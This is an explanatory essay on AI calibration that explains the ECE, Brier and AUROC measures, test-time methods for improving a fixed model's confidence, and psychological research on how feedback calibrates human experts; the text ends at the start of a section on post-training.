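# Whether deployed AI systems can improve their calibration without retraining

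## What calibration is, how it is measured, and what "without retraining" allows

A person or machine that assigns probabilities to its answers is calibrated when those probabilities match how often the answers are right. For example, 80% of the answers it calls 80% likely are right. Weather forecasters can become calibrated through practice because they soon see whether it rained and can learn from their record of hits and misses.

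An AI model in ordinary use has no such record. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, consists of a very large set of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. After release the weights normally stay fixed, even when the model gets questions wrong. Google Research's post *The sleep framework* (October 2026) says deployed models "remain largely static", and *Memento-Skills* (2026) attributes this to the cost and complexity of updating a model continually. Users also rarely report outcomes. Someone who asks a chatbot about a clause in a lease, for example, is unlikely to return to say how the dispute ended. Even if they did, a model with fixed weights and no stored notes would start its next conversation without that information.

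Whether a deployed system can become better calibrated without retraining depends on how calibration is measured and what counts as retraining.

### Where a model's confidence comes from

Confidence is the probability a person or system assigns to an answer being correct. A language model's confidence can be measured in more than one way.

The model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token it could write next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it did write gives the probability of the whole answer:

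$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(\text{token}_t \mid \text{question, earlier tokens})$$

Longer answers tend to have lower probabilities simply because they contain more tokens, so researchers often take the T-th root of the probability, where T is the number of tokens. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that this is the only confidence signal a model produces without being asked. Its weakness is that it measures how likely a particular wording is, and one correct answer can have many wordings. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) notes that a token score need not be a probability of correctness.

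The alternative is verbalized confidence, which the model states in words or numbers, such as "fairly certain" or "I am 80% sure". The model generates this statement as text, like the rest of the answer, and it may not match the answer's token probabilities. Readers also judge a model's confidence by whether it hedges or declines to answer. Most users see only the text, so they cannot use the token probabilities.

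A model's context is everything it reads before it answers, including instructions, examples and any notes that software has stored and pasted in. Post-training follows the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. It turns a base model, which only continues the text it reads, into an assistant that responds to requests. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six models before and after post-training and found that it tends to make calibration worse.

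### The measures, worked through on 100 answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It attaches 90% confidence to 60 of its answers, and 45 of those (75%) are right. It attaches 60% confidence to the other 40, and 20 of those (50%) are right. In all, 65 answers are right.

Overconfidence is the amount by which mean confidence exceeds accuracy, the share of answers that are correct. If a system gives 60 answers at 0.9 confidence and 40 at 0.6, its mean confidence is 0.78. If 65 of those 100 answers are correct, its overconfidence is 0.13.

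Expected calibration error, or ECE, compares confidence with accuracy group by group. One sorts the answers into groups (usually called bins) of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{N}\,\lvert a_k - c_k \rvert$$

Here N is the total number of answers, n<sub>k</sub> the number in group k, a<sub>k</sub> the share of them that are right and c<sub>k</sub> their average confidence. The 90% group contributes 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09 and the 60% group 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04, so the ECE is 0.13.

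The ECE equals the overconfidence in this example only because both groups err in the same direction. If 33 of the 40 less confident answers had been right instead of 20, the model would have been too sure in one group and too unsure in the other. Its overconfidence would have been zero, because its mean confidence would have matched its accuracy, but its ECE would have been 0.18. With all 100 of those answers in a single bin, the ECE would also have been zero. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense rightly complain that published values depend on binning choices that researchers rarely justify. Ten bins of equal width are a common default.

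The Brier score does without bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence c and the outcome z, where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - z_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. At 90% confidence, a right answer adds 0.01 to the total and a wrong one adds 0.81. At 60%, they add 0.16 and 0.36. The total over the 100 answers is 23.0, which gives an average, or Brier score, of 0.230. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probability.

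Neither figure isolates discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones, which forecasters call resolution. The usual measure for that is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet: draw one right and one wrong answer at random, and bet that the right one carries the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. With ties counted as half a win,

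$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

The example contains 65 × 35 = 2,275 such pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 900 of them and the lower in 300, and the remaining 1,075 are ties. Counting each tie as half a win gives an AUROC of 1,437.5 / 2,275, or about 0.63. The formula in Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense counts only outright wins and would give 0.40, which makes the model look worse than guessing even though its confidence carries some information. Ties are common wherever confidence comes in a few round numbers.

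All of these measures need only a confidence and a judgment of right or wrong for each answer, and most benchmarks already supply both. (Essays and other open-ended output are harder to measure because it is less clear what "right" means.) Even so, developers seldom publish the results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures, although OpenAI had included some in its earlier report on GPT-4. They offer this as an illustration, not a complete survey.

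### Honest numbers and informative numbers

Suppose someone who has checked all 100 answers replaces every "90%" with 75% and every "60%" with 50%. This is recalibration, which means replacing a stated confidence with one computed from past outcomes. Suppose someone else replaces every number with 65%, the model's overall accuracy.

| Confidence shown | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
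| 90% and 60%, as the model stated | 0.13 | 0.2300 | 0.63 |
| 75% and 50% | 0 | 0.2125 | 0.63 |
| 65% every time | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.50 |

Both replacements are perfectly calibrated on these answers. The first leaves AUROC unchanged because AUROC depends only on the order of the answers, which stays the same. The second removes that order. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, borrow a similar example from earlier psychologists, in which a doctor who gives every unborn child a 50% chance of being a boy is calibrated but tells the parents nothing. A second doctor is often wrong when certain, but the children this doctor is certain are boys do turn out to be boys more often than the rest, so the predictions are more informative despite being badly calibrated.

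If a product passes its less confident answers to a human, the 75%/50% version lets it hold back 40 answers and raise the accuracy of the rest from 65% to 75%. The version that shows 65% every time gives it no way to tell which answers to hold back. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense regard AUROC as less useful for deployment than calibration because it doesn't assess the confidence values themselves. That is fair for a reader who sees "90%" and must decide whether to double-check, but much less so where software only sorts answers from most to least certain, because only the order matters there.

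In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how the Brier score combines the two qualities. In the form given by Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*,

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(a_k - c_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(a_k - \bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

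where ā is the overall share of right answers and each group holds answers with the same stated confidence. Reliability, in spite of its name, is a penalty: the squared gap between confidence and accuracy. Resolution is a credit for groups whose accuracy lies far from the average. Uncertainty depends only on how often the answers are right, and no choice of confidence numbers alters it. For the model's original numbers the terms are 0.0175, 0.0150 and 0.2275, and 0.0175 − 0.0150 + 0.2275 = 0.2300.

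Siegert showed that each term is also a score or a difference between two scores, so the table above already contains the whole split. Reliability is the first Brier score minus the second (0.2300 − 0.2125), resolution is the third minus the second (0.2275 − 0.2125), and uncertainty is the third by itself. The model's own numbers score worse than a flat 65%. Its confidence contained information about which answers were right, but its overconfidence worsened the score slightly more than that information improved it.

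The split shows the limit of what correcting the numbers can achieve. Zhu and Ebert, who work on checking weather forecasts, write that statistical correction can in principle always fix reliability but cannot improve resolution. In the example, recalibration can gain at most 0.0175. Going further means telling the 45 right answers in the 90% group from the 15 wrong ones, which takes some other source of information because all 60 share the same figure.

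Even the 0.0175 is too favorable, because the 75% and 50% figures come from the same answers the table scores, which guarantees an ECE of zero. On the next 100 answers, the shares of correct answers would differ somewhat and the ECE would be above zero, possibly well above with many small groups. Calculating these figures also requires knowing which answers were right, and that information is usually missing for a deployed model.

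Stone and Opel distinguish three kinds of feedback a forecaster can receive. Outcome feedback is information about whether a particular answer was right. Performance feedback compares confidence with accuracy over many answers, as in "you were right on 45 of the 60 answers you were 90% sure of". Environmental feedback is information about the subject; their example is telling a doctor that a high fever is associated with pneumonia. Only environmental feedback bears directly on which answers are wrong.

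### What can change while the weights stay fixed

Retraining means changing the weights of the model that produces the answers. A deployed product has many other parts, and its operator can change all of them without retraining.

The operator can change the question. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, for instance, reduce a model's overconfidence by showing it its own answer as though the user had written it, then asking how likely the answer is to be correct. The operator can also change the context by adding instructions, worked examples or a memory of earlier cases. Someone with access to the model's internals can use the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer to estimate whether the answer is right. A formula can convert the stated confidence into a corrected one, as when 90% became 75%. Software can also check the answer against a document, a calculation or a second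 model.

Some of these methods involve a kind of training. A correction formula has parameters that someone must fit to data, and a program that reads the model's internal activity may have its own weights. These methods still count as "without retraining" because the model that answers the questions does not change.

Some systems appear to learn while in use but are actually retrained at short intervals, so they don't meet the "without retraining" condition. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, retrains its coding model Composer on users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports releasing a new version as often as every five hours. *CLaaS* (2026) offers a similar loop as a service, loading new weights into the running model.

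*TTCL* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, October 2026) presents a harder case, Test-Time Calibration Learning, which uses the questions a model is asked in deployment and doesn't need anyone to supply the right answers. The model attempts each question several times. The method treats the most common answer as correct and uses each answer's share of the attempts as its target confidence, so an answer given in six of eight attempts gets a target of 0.75. Reinforcement learning, which is training that makes rewarded behaviour more likely, then moves the model's stated confidence towards the target.

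On a set of competition mathematics problems, the method lowered the ECE of the small open model Qwen3-4B from 0.383 to 0.091 and raised its AUROC from 0.703 to 0.910. The larger Qwen3-8B, which had already had calibration training on mathematics, went from an ECE of 0.730 to 0.290 on factual questions, a big improvement but still a poor result. A model that learns from its own majority answers can drift into repeating one wrong answer with near-total confidence. Zhang and colleagues reduce this risk by computing the targets from a slow-moving average of earlier attempts. The method runs at the time of use and needs no labels, but it is still retraining because it changes the model's weights.

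The same goes for a lighter method from Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*. It trains a small add-on, equal to 0.01–0.02% of the model's parameters, on between 6% and 26% of the incoming questions. For the small model Llama 3.2-3B, the updates reduced the ECE of stated confidence from 0.170 to 0.050. However, the target for those updates came from the unmodified model. It was the probability the model gave to the token "True" when asked whether its answer was true, compared with the same probability for rival answers. Used directly, with no change to the weights, that signal already had an ECE of 0.065, so most of the improvement was available without retraining. The updates lowered ECE by a further 0.015 and reduced the computation per question, since the direct method takes five extra passes through the model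 each time.

### What would count as an improvement

Improving a deployed system's calibration can mean different things, and a method can achieve one without helping with another.

They may mean the model's own report, so that when the model writes "90%" the figure is closer to how often it is right. Rewording the question or adding to the context can affect what the model writes. A correction formula cannot, because it changes only the number shown to the user. This matters most for agents, systems in which a model carries out a task in many steps and decides along the way whether to act, ask or look something up. Those decisions depend on the model's confidence at the time, before any correction to the final figure. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense make the related point that scoring confidence only on the final answer misses overconfident errors earlier in the reasoning.

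Or they may mean the output of the whole system. If answers marked "75%" are right 75% of the time, the number is accurate, and it doesn't matter to the user whether the model or a line of code produced it. By this standard the formula succeeds completely, and so does an outside check that lowers the confidence of answers it cannot confirm.

Methods also differ in how long the gain lasts. A note in the context such as "you have been overconfident today" disappears with the conversation unless some software saves it and brings it back. A correction formula or a standing instruction lasts as long as the operator keeps it in place. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) gives some evidence that a system can also keep accumulating experience in this way. In the experiment, an agent with fixed weights worked through 97 simulated banking requests, four rounds each. After every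 attempt, the agent learned only whether it had succeeded, and it wrote a short rule for itself in an external store that it could search later. Its success rate was 1.6 times that of the same agent without the store.

Employees of the company that makes the memory system wrote the paper. The test measured task success, and its verdicts were always accurate, while feedback in real use would sometimes be wrong. The result shows that experience can build up around a fixed model, but it leaves open whether the model's calibration would improve. In a second experiment, the notes came from agents that had also seen the correct solution after each failure. Two different models each did better when reading the notes that the other had built up. The improvement was in the stored notes, so a model that loses access to them loses the improvement.

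## How feedback makes human experts calibrated

The agent in the banking experiment kept its lessons in an outside store, while people keep theirs in memory. In a few professions, such lessons have brought people's stated probabilities very close to how often the events actually happen. In others, including some with long training and high stakes, the probabilities remain far off. Psychologists have compared these professions and have also tried to train volunteers to be well calibrated, usually by showing them how well their confidence matched their results.

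### Which experts are calibrated

Meteorologists are the best-known example. In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer for Western Australia, proposed giving every weather prediction a numerical probability, and American forecasters later estimated the probability of rain as part of their daily work. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, described operational and experimental programs in the United States and concluded that forecasters could give reliable probabilities for rain and the day's highest and lowest temperatures. The popular book *Risk Intelligence*, quoted in the Behavioral Scientist's *Who's more accurate*, reports that when forecasters put the chance of rain at 90%, it rained almost 90% of the time.

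The same book compares the forecasters with doctors. Only about 15% of the patients whom doctors thought 90% likely to have pneumonia had it. *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 2009, first published in 1981) examines physicians treating patients with possible pneumonia at an outpatient clinic. The physicians overestimated the probability of pneumonia, but they sensibly considered which symptoms were more informative and appeared to account correctly for how common the disease was. Their estimates therefore showed some discrimination despite very poor calibration.

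Later surveys with written cases found the same tendency. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (2021), resident physicians, attending physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants all overestimated the probability of disease, both before and after a test result. In *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* (2024), 414 family physicians in Istanbul gave a median estimate of 10% for breast cancer in a case where the evidence supported 0.2%. Their median estimate was 5% for both cervical and colorectal cancer, where the evidence supported 0.01% and 0.06% respectively. Clinicians may overestimate partly out of caution, since missing a cancer does more harm than ordering a needless test, but a patient who takes the estimate literally will still overestimate their own risk.

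In bridge, the pair that wins the bidding must fulfil a "contract" to win a set number of rounds, and good play depends on judging how likely the contract is to succeed. In 1987, Gideon Keren asked players for those probabilities and found that experienced tournament players were almost perfectly calibrated, while amateurs were overconfident. Kelly and Mandel, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, list racetrack bettors with bridge experts and meteorologists among the few well-calibrated groups of experts, and point out that all three learn quickly how their judgments turned out.

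Most other people are overconfident. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) reviewed the early research in *Calibration of Probabilities* and found overconfidence in most tasks, especially when people estimated ranges. When people gave ranges they thought were 98% likely to contain an unknown number, the true value fell outside them 20% to 50% of the time instead of 2%. Intelligence analysts are sometimes underconfident. Mandel and Barnes found underconfidence in more than 2,000 intelligence forecasts, and related work found it was strongest where analysts probably felt the most pressure to account for their mistakes.

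### The case for feedback, and its rivals

The usual explanation for these differences is that calibrated experts get prompt, unambiguous feedback on many similar cases. A weather forecaster makes the same kind of forecast hundreds of times a year. Doctors get less clear feedback, because a patient may recover even if the diagnosis was wrong, or go to another clinic, and the next patient has a different complaint. According to Kelly and Mandel, intelligence analysts may receive no performance feedback at all, and any they do receive is not timely or comprehensive.

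Forecasters need many outcomes to detect miscalibration. Suppose events a forecaster rates at 80% happen only 70% of the time. Out of ten such forecasts, about seven will come true, but a perfectly calibrated forecaster would also get seven or fewer about a third of the time by chance. Over 100 forecasts, a calibrated forecaster would get 70 or fewer only about 1% of the time, so the error is much easier to detect. Someone who makes a few dozen varied predictions a year and keeps no record has almost no way to notice a ten-point error. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, argue on theoretical grounds that without outcome feedback, even a consistent forecaster should expect to be calibrated only on events that he or she regards as independent of one another.

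Still, comparing professions can't by itself show that feedback improves calibration, because weather forecasters differ from doctors in many ways besides feedback. Lichtenstein and colleagues found the forecasters' record encouraging, but could not tell whether the forecasters were accurate on temperature ranges because of training, experience, special instructions or the kind of quantity they predict.

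Practice alone does not seem to be enough to make experts calibrated. Krawczyk and Wilamowski (2022), in *Calibration and incentives*, repeated Keren's study with 190 bridge players at four amateur tournaments in Warsaw. After the bidding on a deal, players privately wrote down the chance that the contract would succeed, for a total of 2,318 forecasts. About 40% of the contracts they considered impossible or very unlikely succeeded, and only about 75% of those they considered certain or almost certain did. These players had practice, and they also saw an unambiguous result as soon as they had played each deal.

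They also lacked a number to compare with the result. As Krawczyk and Wilamowski note, bridge players think about their chances but rarely put a figure on them, whereas a meteorologist publishes one. That cannot be the full explanation, because Keren's experts did not normally write down probabilities either. They may have become well calibrated in another way, such as by knowing the odds of the different ways the unseen cards can lie.

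The Warsaw study also tested incentives. At two of the tournaments, three randomly drawn players each received 100 złoty (about €23) for taking part. At the other two, three randomly drawn players each received between nothing and 200 złoty, depending on their average Brier score. Paying for accuracy made no detectable difference. Krawczyk and Wilamowski take this to suggest that poor calibration comes from intellectual limits rather than lack of effort, though they allow that the players may already have been trying hard. The sums were also small. The earlier results their paper reviews conflict. Schraw and colleagues found in 1993 that incentives improved calibration. Yates, Lee and Bush found in 1997 that Americans were more overconfident when they had to bet on their answers than when they only stated a probability, while betting made no difference for Chinese participants.

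If motives do matter, they can also make calibration worse. In *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, Bickel and Kim checked 14 months of the American television channel's forecasts for 42 places. Near-term forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated, but those below 30% and above 90% were not. Overall, the channel overstated the chance of rain, most of all from April to September. A broadcaster may prefer to err toward rain because viewers mind unexpected rain more than unexpected dry weather, but the figures don't show whether this was the motive. Whatever the reason, the channel published some poorly calibrated forecasts even though it could easily compare them with the weather.

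Selection is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. Some people seem to be calibrated without any help. In *Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), about a third of the volunteers already used probabilities quite well on some tasks before training began. If such people are more likely to become forecasters, or to stay in the job, a profession can be calibrated even if nobody learned calibration on the job. To separate selection from learning, researchers have to measure the same people before and after feedback.

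### What one session of feedback can do

In Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's first experiment, each volunteer went through 11 sessions of 200 general-knowledge questions. For each question, the volunteer chose one of two answers and gave the probability that it was right. After each session, an experimenter spent 5 to 10 minutes going over the volunteer's results, with a graph of confidence against accuracy and figures for the Brier score, calibration and overconfidence. The volunteers received this performance feedback but no outcome feedback, meaning that they never learned the correct answer to any question.

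Calibration improved considerably, and almost all of the improvement came immediately after the first round of feedback. A second experiment, with three sessions instead of 11, gave the same pattern.

Such fast learning suggests that the volunteers were picking up something simple. Looking at a graph would not have taught them more geography or history, but ten minutes was long enough to discover that their "certain" answers were often wrong and to start writing smaller numbers. Their discrimination did not improve, as one would expect if they were in effect recalibrating their figures in their heads without getting better at spotting their mistakes.

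The training also transferred poorly, with modest improvement on several related tasks and none on two others. This pattern fits a habit of lowering one's stated confidence by a certain amount, which helps only where that confidence is too high by about that amount. A general skill of judging their own knowledge should have helped the volunteers on every task.

### The hard-easy effect

People are most overconfident on hard questions. As questions get easier, their overconfidence shrinks, and on very easy ones they become underconfident. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect. It arises because people's confidence changes less with difficulty than their accuracy does.

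A fixed correction is risky because one learned on a hard test may not suit an easy one. Suppose someone averages 75% confidence on a hard test but gets 65% right, and so learns to subtract ten points. On an easy test, the same person might average 80% confidence and get 85% right. Subtracting ten points there would widen the gap from five points to 15.

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities*, compared three groups in a follow-up study. Twelve people had no training. Fifteen had been through the earlier training, which showed them their own errors, between three months and a year before. The other eight were "experts", a group made up of researchers who studied overconfidence, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff themselves, and research assistants who had read the same literature.

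All participants answered 500 questions about which of two places had more people, which of two cities was farther from a third, or which of two historical events came first. They rated their confidence in each answer from 50% (a pure guess) to 100%. Researchers often define a hard question as one that many participants get wrong, which artificially inflates the hard-easy effect. To avoid this, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff set each question's difficulty in advance by dividing the larger population, distance or number of years elapsed by the smaller. The 250 questions with the highest ratios counted as easy and the rest as hard. The method worked, since participants got 81.4% of the easy questions right and 57.8% of the hard ones.

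| | Untrained | Trained | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers correct | 68.4% | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| Overconfidence | +0.057 | −0.029 | −0.068 |
| Calibration score (lower is better) | 0.0118 | 0.0055 | 0.0100 |
| Sensitivity to difficulty (1 is ideal) | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy at which confidence would be about right | 78% | 63% | 58% |

The calibration score is the reliability term from Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score. The trained group scored clearly better than the other two, and the experts scored no better than the untrained people. All eight experts were underconfident, whereas 11 of the 12 untrained people were overconfident. In Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's older data, 19 employees of the Oregon Research Institute who did similar work but knew nothing about calibration were severely overconfident. The experts seem to have known that people are usually overconfident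 and tried so hard to avoid it that they overcorrected.

Their caution did help at the top of the scale. Untrained participants claimed to be 100% sure on 22.4% of questions and were right on 85% of those. The experts claimed certainty on 7.7% and were right on 97%, and the trained group did almost as well. At the bottom of the scale, the experts were underconfident. Five of them gave their confidence as 50%, equivalent to guessing, on 19% of the easy questions, but got 65% of those right.

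Sensitivity to difficulty compares how much confidence changed between the hard and easy halves with how much accuracy changed:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{c_{\text{easy}} - c_{\text{hard}}}{a_{\text{easy}} - a_{\text{hard}}}$$

Here c is mean confidence and a is the share of correct answers. Accuracy was about 24 points higher on the easy questions than on the hard ones. A person with the trained group's average sensitivity of 0.30 would raise confidence by only 7 points, and one with the experts' average of 0.60 would raise it by 14. Everyone was less sensitive than they should have been. The experts were significantly more sensitive than the other groups, but the trained participants were no more sensitive than the untrained ones.

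That casts doubt on the trained group's better result. The last row of the table shows the percentage of correct answers at which each group's confidence would match its accuracy, which was 63% for the trained group and 78% for the untrained group. The trained group got 67% right both on this test and in the last round of training. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff concede that this group may just have been lucky to face a test as difficult as the one they had practiced on. On an easier test, the caution they had learned would have made them underconfident, and the untrained group might have been better calibrated.

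The obvious remedy is to estimate a question's difficulty separately and then adjust one's confidence for it. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff doubted that this comes naturally, because a question seems easy to people when they feel sure of the answer. Both were more sensitive to difficulty than the average expert, but neither had consciously adjusted for it, and they wrote that they did not know how they had done it.

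### Three kinds of feedback, with separate effects

If performance feedback only teaches people to shift their numbers, they must need something else to improve their discrimination. Benson and Önkal (1992), in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, had participants make 55 forecasts about football games in each of four sessions. Some got feedback on their calibration and some on their discrimination, meaning how well they distinguished likely winners from likely losers. According to Stone and Opel, the calibration feedback improved calibration, mainly by reducing overconfidence, but left discrimination unchanged. The discrimination feedback did not improve anything.

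Stone and Opel then compared performance feedback with environmental feedback in a single field, art history. They showed 84 students with no background in the field 100 slides of artworks, half hard to date and half easy. For each slide, the students gave the probability that the work came from the later of two periods. One group then received performance feedback from an experimenter, who spent a few minutes with each student going over a graph of their own calibration and advised them to avoid extreme probabilities where appropriate. A second group received environmental feedback, a 30-minute lecture on the characteristics of each period. A third group did an unrelated task. All three groups then judged another 100 slides.

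| Before → after | Performance feedback | Environmental feedback | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence, hard slides | 0.188 → 0.106 | 0.176 → 0.184 | 0.188 → 0.168 |
| Overconfidence, easy slides | 0.042 → −0.022 | 0.041 → 0.112 | 0.049 → 0.023 |
| Discrimination, hard slides | 0.048 → 0.039 | 0.054 → 0.092 | 0.055 → 0.056 |
| Discrimination, easy slides | 0.106 → 0.116 | 0.109 → 0.141 | 0.112 → 0.135 |

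The discrimination figures are the resolution term of the Brier score, so higher is better. Students who had seen their own graphs became less overconfident but no better at discrimination. They reduced their overconfidence by largely giving up the answers 0% and 100%, which were the other groups' most common answers and generally the worst calibrated. Students who had heard the lecture got better at discrimination. On the hard slides their accuracy rose from 57% to 71%, but their confidence rose at least as much as their accuracy, and on the easy slides their overconfidence nearly tripled.

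Some of the differences in the table are not statistically significant. Compared with the group that got no feedback, the performance group's drop in overconfidence and the lecture group's gain in discrimination were significant only for the hard slides. The control group improved on the easy slides without feedback, perhaps from practice. The increase in overconfidence after the lecture was significant only for the easy slides. On the hard slides, only the lecture improved the Brier score significantly more than no feedback did (from 0.287 to 0.233), so knowing more about art helped despite the extra overconfidence.

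Teaching people about a subject can also make them less overconfident. In a 1977 experiment, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff let some participants study samples of European and American handwriting. Those participants got 71% right, compared with 51% for those who had not studied, and were less overconfident. Stone and Opel attribute the drop in overconfidence to the hard-easy effect, because the training had turned a hard test into a moderate one. In their own study, teaching made students more overconfident. They attribute this to the lecture, which presented the marks of each period as firm rules and so may have led students to expect nearly perfect scores. The handwriting participants had to work out rules for themselves and had less reason to think they had mastered the subject.

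Information can raise people's confidence without making them more accurate. Stuart Oskamp showed this in 1965 by giving clinical psychologists and students more and more details about one young man's life. Their confidence kept rising, but their accuracy on questions about him barely changed.

Outcome feedback has the least consistent record, though it is the kind everyday life supplies. Arkes and colleagues gave volunteers five practice questions that looked easy but were hard. Those who found out how badly they had done were slightly underconfident on the next 30 questions, while the others were overconfident. But Stankov and Crawford found that outcome feedback on a vocabulary test increased overconfidence. Stone and Opel reconcile these results by suggesting that outcome feedback helps only to the extent that it gives people an accurate idea of how well they are doing overall. Five surprising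 failures do this immediately, but people who get a mix of right and wrong answers may overestimate how well they are doing unless someone keeps count.

Seeing outcomes can also do harm when people react to each one. In a 2022 study of inflation forecasts, Niu and Harvey found that telling people the actual inflation figure reduced their overconfidence and their tendency to forecast too high, and the benefit persisted after the feedback stopped. More feedback brought no further gain, much as in the 11-session experiment. But feedback after every forecast also made the forecasts more erratic, which canceled the benefit to overall accuracy.

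Haddara and Rahnev (2022) found the same division between calibration and discrimination in a much simpler judgment. In two experiments with 518 adults, about half the participants received feedback after every trial of a visual task on whether they had been right. Even after seven days, the feedback did not improve their performance or their ability to tell their correct responses from their mistakes, but it did improve their calibration by changing how they used the confidence scale.

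By contrast, Sharp, Cutler and Penrod reported in 1988 that performance feedback improved discrimination but not calibration. Stone and Opel suspect that this result is an artifact. Participants in that study had to produce their own answers, and the analysis left out the questions they skipped, which were more than a third of the total. With few judgments left per person, just using a wider variety of percentages would raise the discrimination score. This explanation is plausible, but Stone and Opel did not test it.

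### Whether training holds up in practice

The most realistic evidence comes from geopolitical forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Volunteers assigned probabilities to world events and later learned what had happened. Chang and colleagues (2016) reported that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% relative to untrained forecasters over four years of tournaments. Moore and colleagues (2017) found that training that included performance feedback was associated with better calibration, mainly because it reduced overconfidence. Since the training also taught general methods of reasoning, we can't tell from these results how much of the benefit came from the feedback.

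A smaller tournament found a similar but weaker effect. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice had 153 business students make 52 forecasts about college football over 11 weeks. Less than 30 minutes with the more challenging of their training exercises modestly reduced overconfidence and improved accuracy.

Professionals are a stricter test because they already have their own habits. Kelly and Mandel gave 70 Canadian intelligence analysts a commercial online course lasting three to four hours. The analysts took a series of tests and saw the correct answers and how their confidence compared with their accuracy. They also learned a routine for making estimates. In one step, they asked themselves whether they would rather bet on their own answer or on a game with known odds. Someone who claims 90% confidence but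 prefers a game with a 90% chance of winning is less than 90% sure. In another step, they assumed their answer was wrong and thought of reasons why.

The analysts answered 40 questions about a week before the course and 40 after it, usually a day or two later. Half asked them to judge a statement about which of two cities was larger and say how sure they were. The other half asked for a range they were 90% sure contained a city's population.

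The analysts began overconfident on the ranges and became better calibrated, but they began underconfident on the true-or-false statements and the course made them more so. Those who improved most on one type of question did not tend to improve most on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made everyone less confident without making them better at monitoring their own knowledge. This fits the course's content, which repeatedly warned participants to start with very wide ranges. The study had no untrained comparison group, and it tested the analysts too soon after the course to show whether even the drop in confidence lasted.

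The last part of the course encourages analysts to keep recording and scoring the estimates they make at work, as weather forecasters can do every day. But analysts can't score an estimate until they know how it turned out, and they seldom find out.

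## How well calibrated trained models are when they are deployed

A machine-learning model in training, unlike an intelligence analyst, receives the correct answer after every guess. Once deployed, it keeps whatever calibration training produced, and how good that calibration is depends on what the training rewarded.

### From image classifiers to language models

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) compared two image classifiers, a five-layer network of a 1990s design and a modern network with 110 layers. The older network's average confidence roughly matched its accuracy. The modern network was more accurate, but its average confidence was much higher than its accuracy. After a large network has learned to label nearly all its training images correctly, further training can still improve its training score by raising its confidence in those labels. That extra confidence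 is unjustified on new images, where the network does make mistakes.

Calibration can also get worse when the data change. In 2019 Ovadia and colleagues tested classifiers on images that they had blurred or otherwise distorted. As the distortion increased, accuracy and calibration both got worse, whichever method they used to estimate confidence. Deployed systems face the same problem when a camera lens gets dirty or a hospital starts seeing different patients.

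Base language models turned out better than this history suggested. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues summarize earlier work, including OpenAI's report on GPT-4, as showing that base models are generally well calibrated and that post-training damages this. The good start has a simple mathematical reason. In the first stage of training, the penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Suppose that after a certain kind of text the next token is "B" in a share q of cases. A model that gives "B" the probability p then has an average penalty of

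$$L(p) = -q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest when p = q. Like the Brier score, this is a proper scoring rule. An exam question followed by its answer is just more text to predict, so the same pressure applies to the answer letter. Image classifiers usually minimize the same penalty, but they see the same images many times over and can memorize them, whereas a language model sees most of its text only once or a few times.

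### What post-training does

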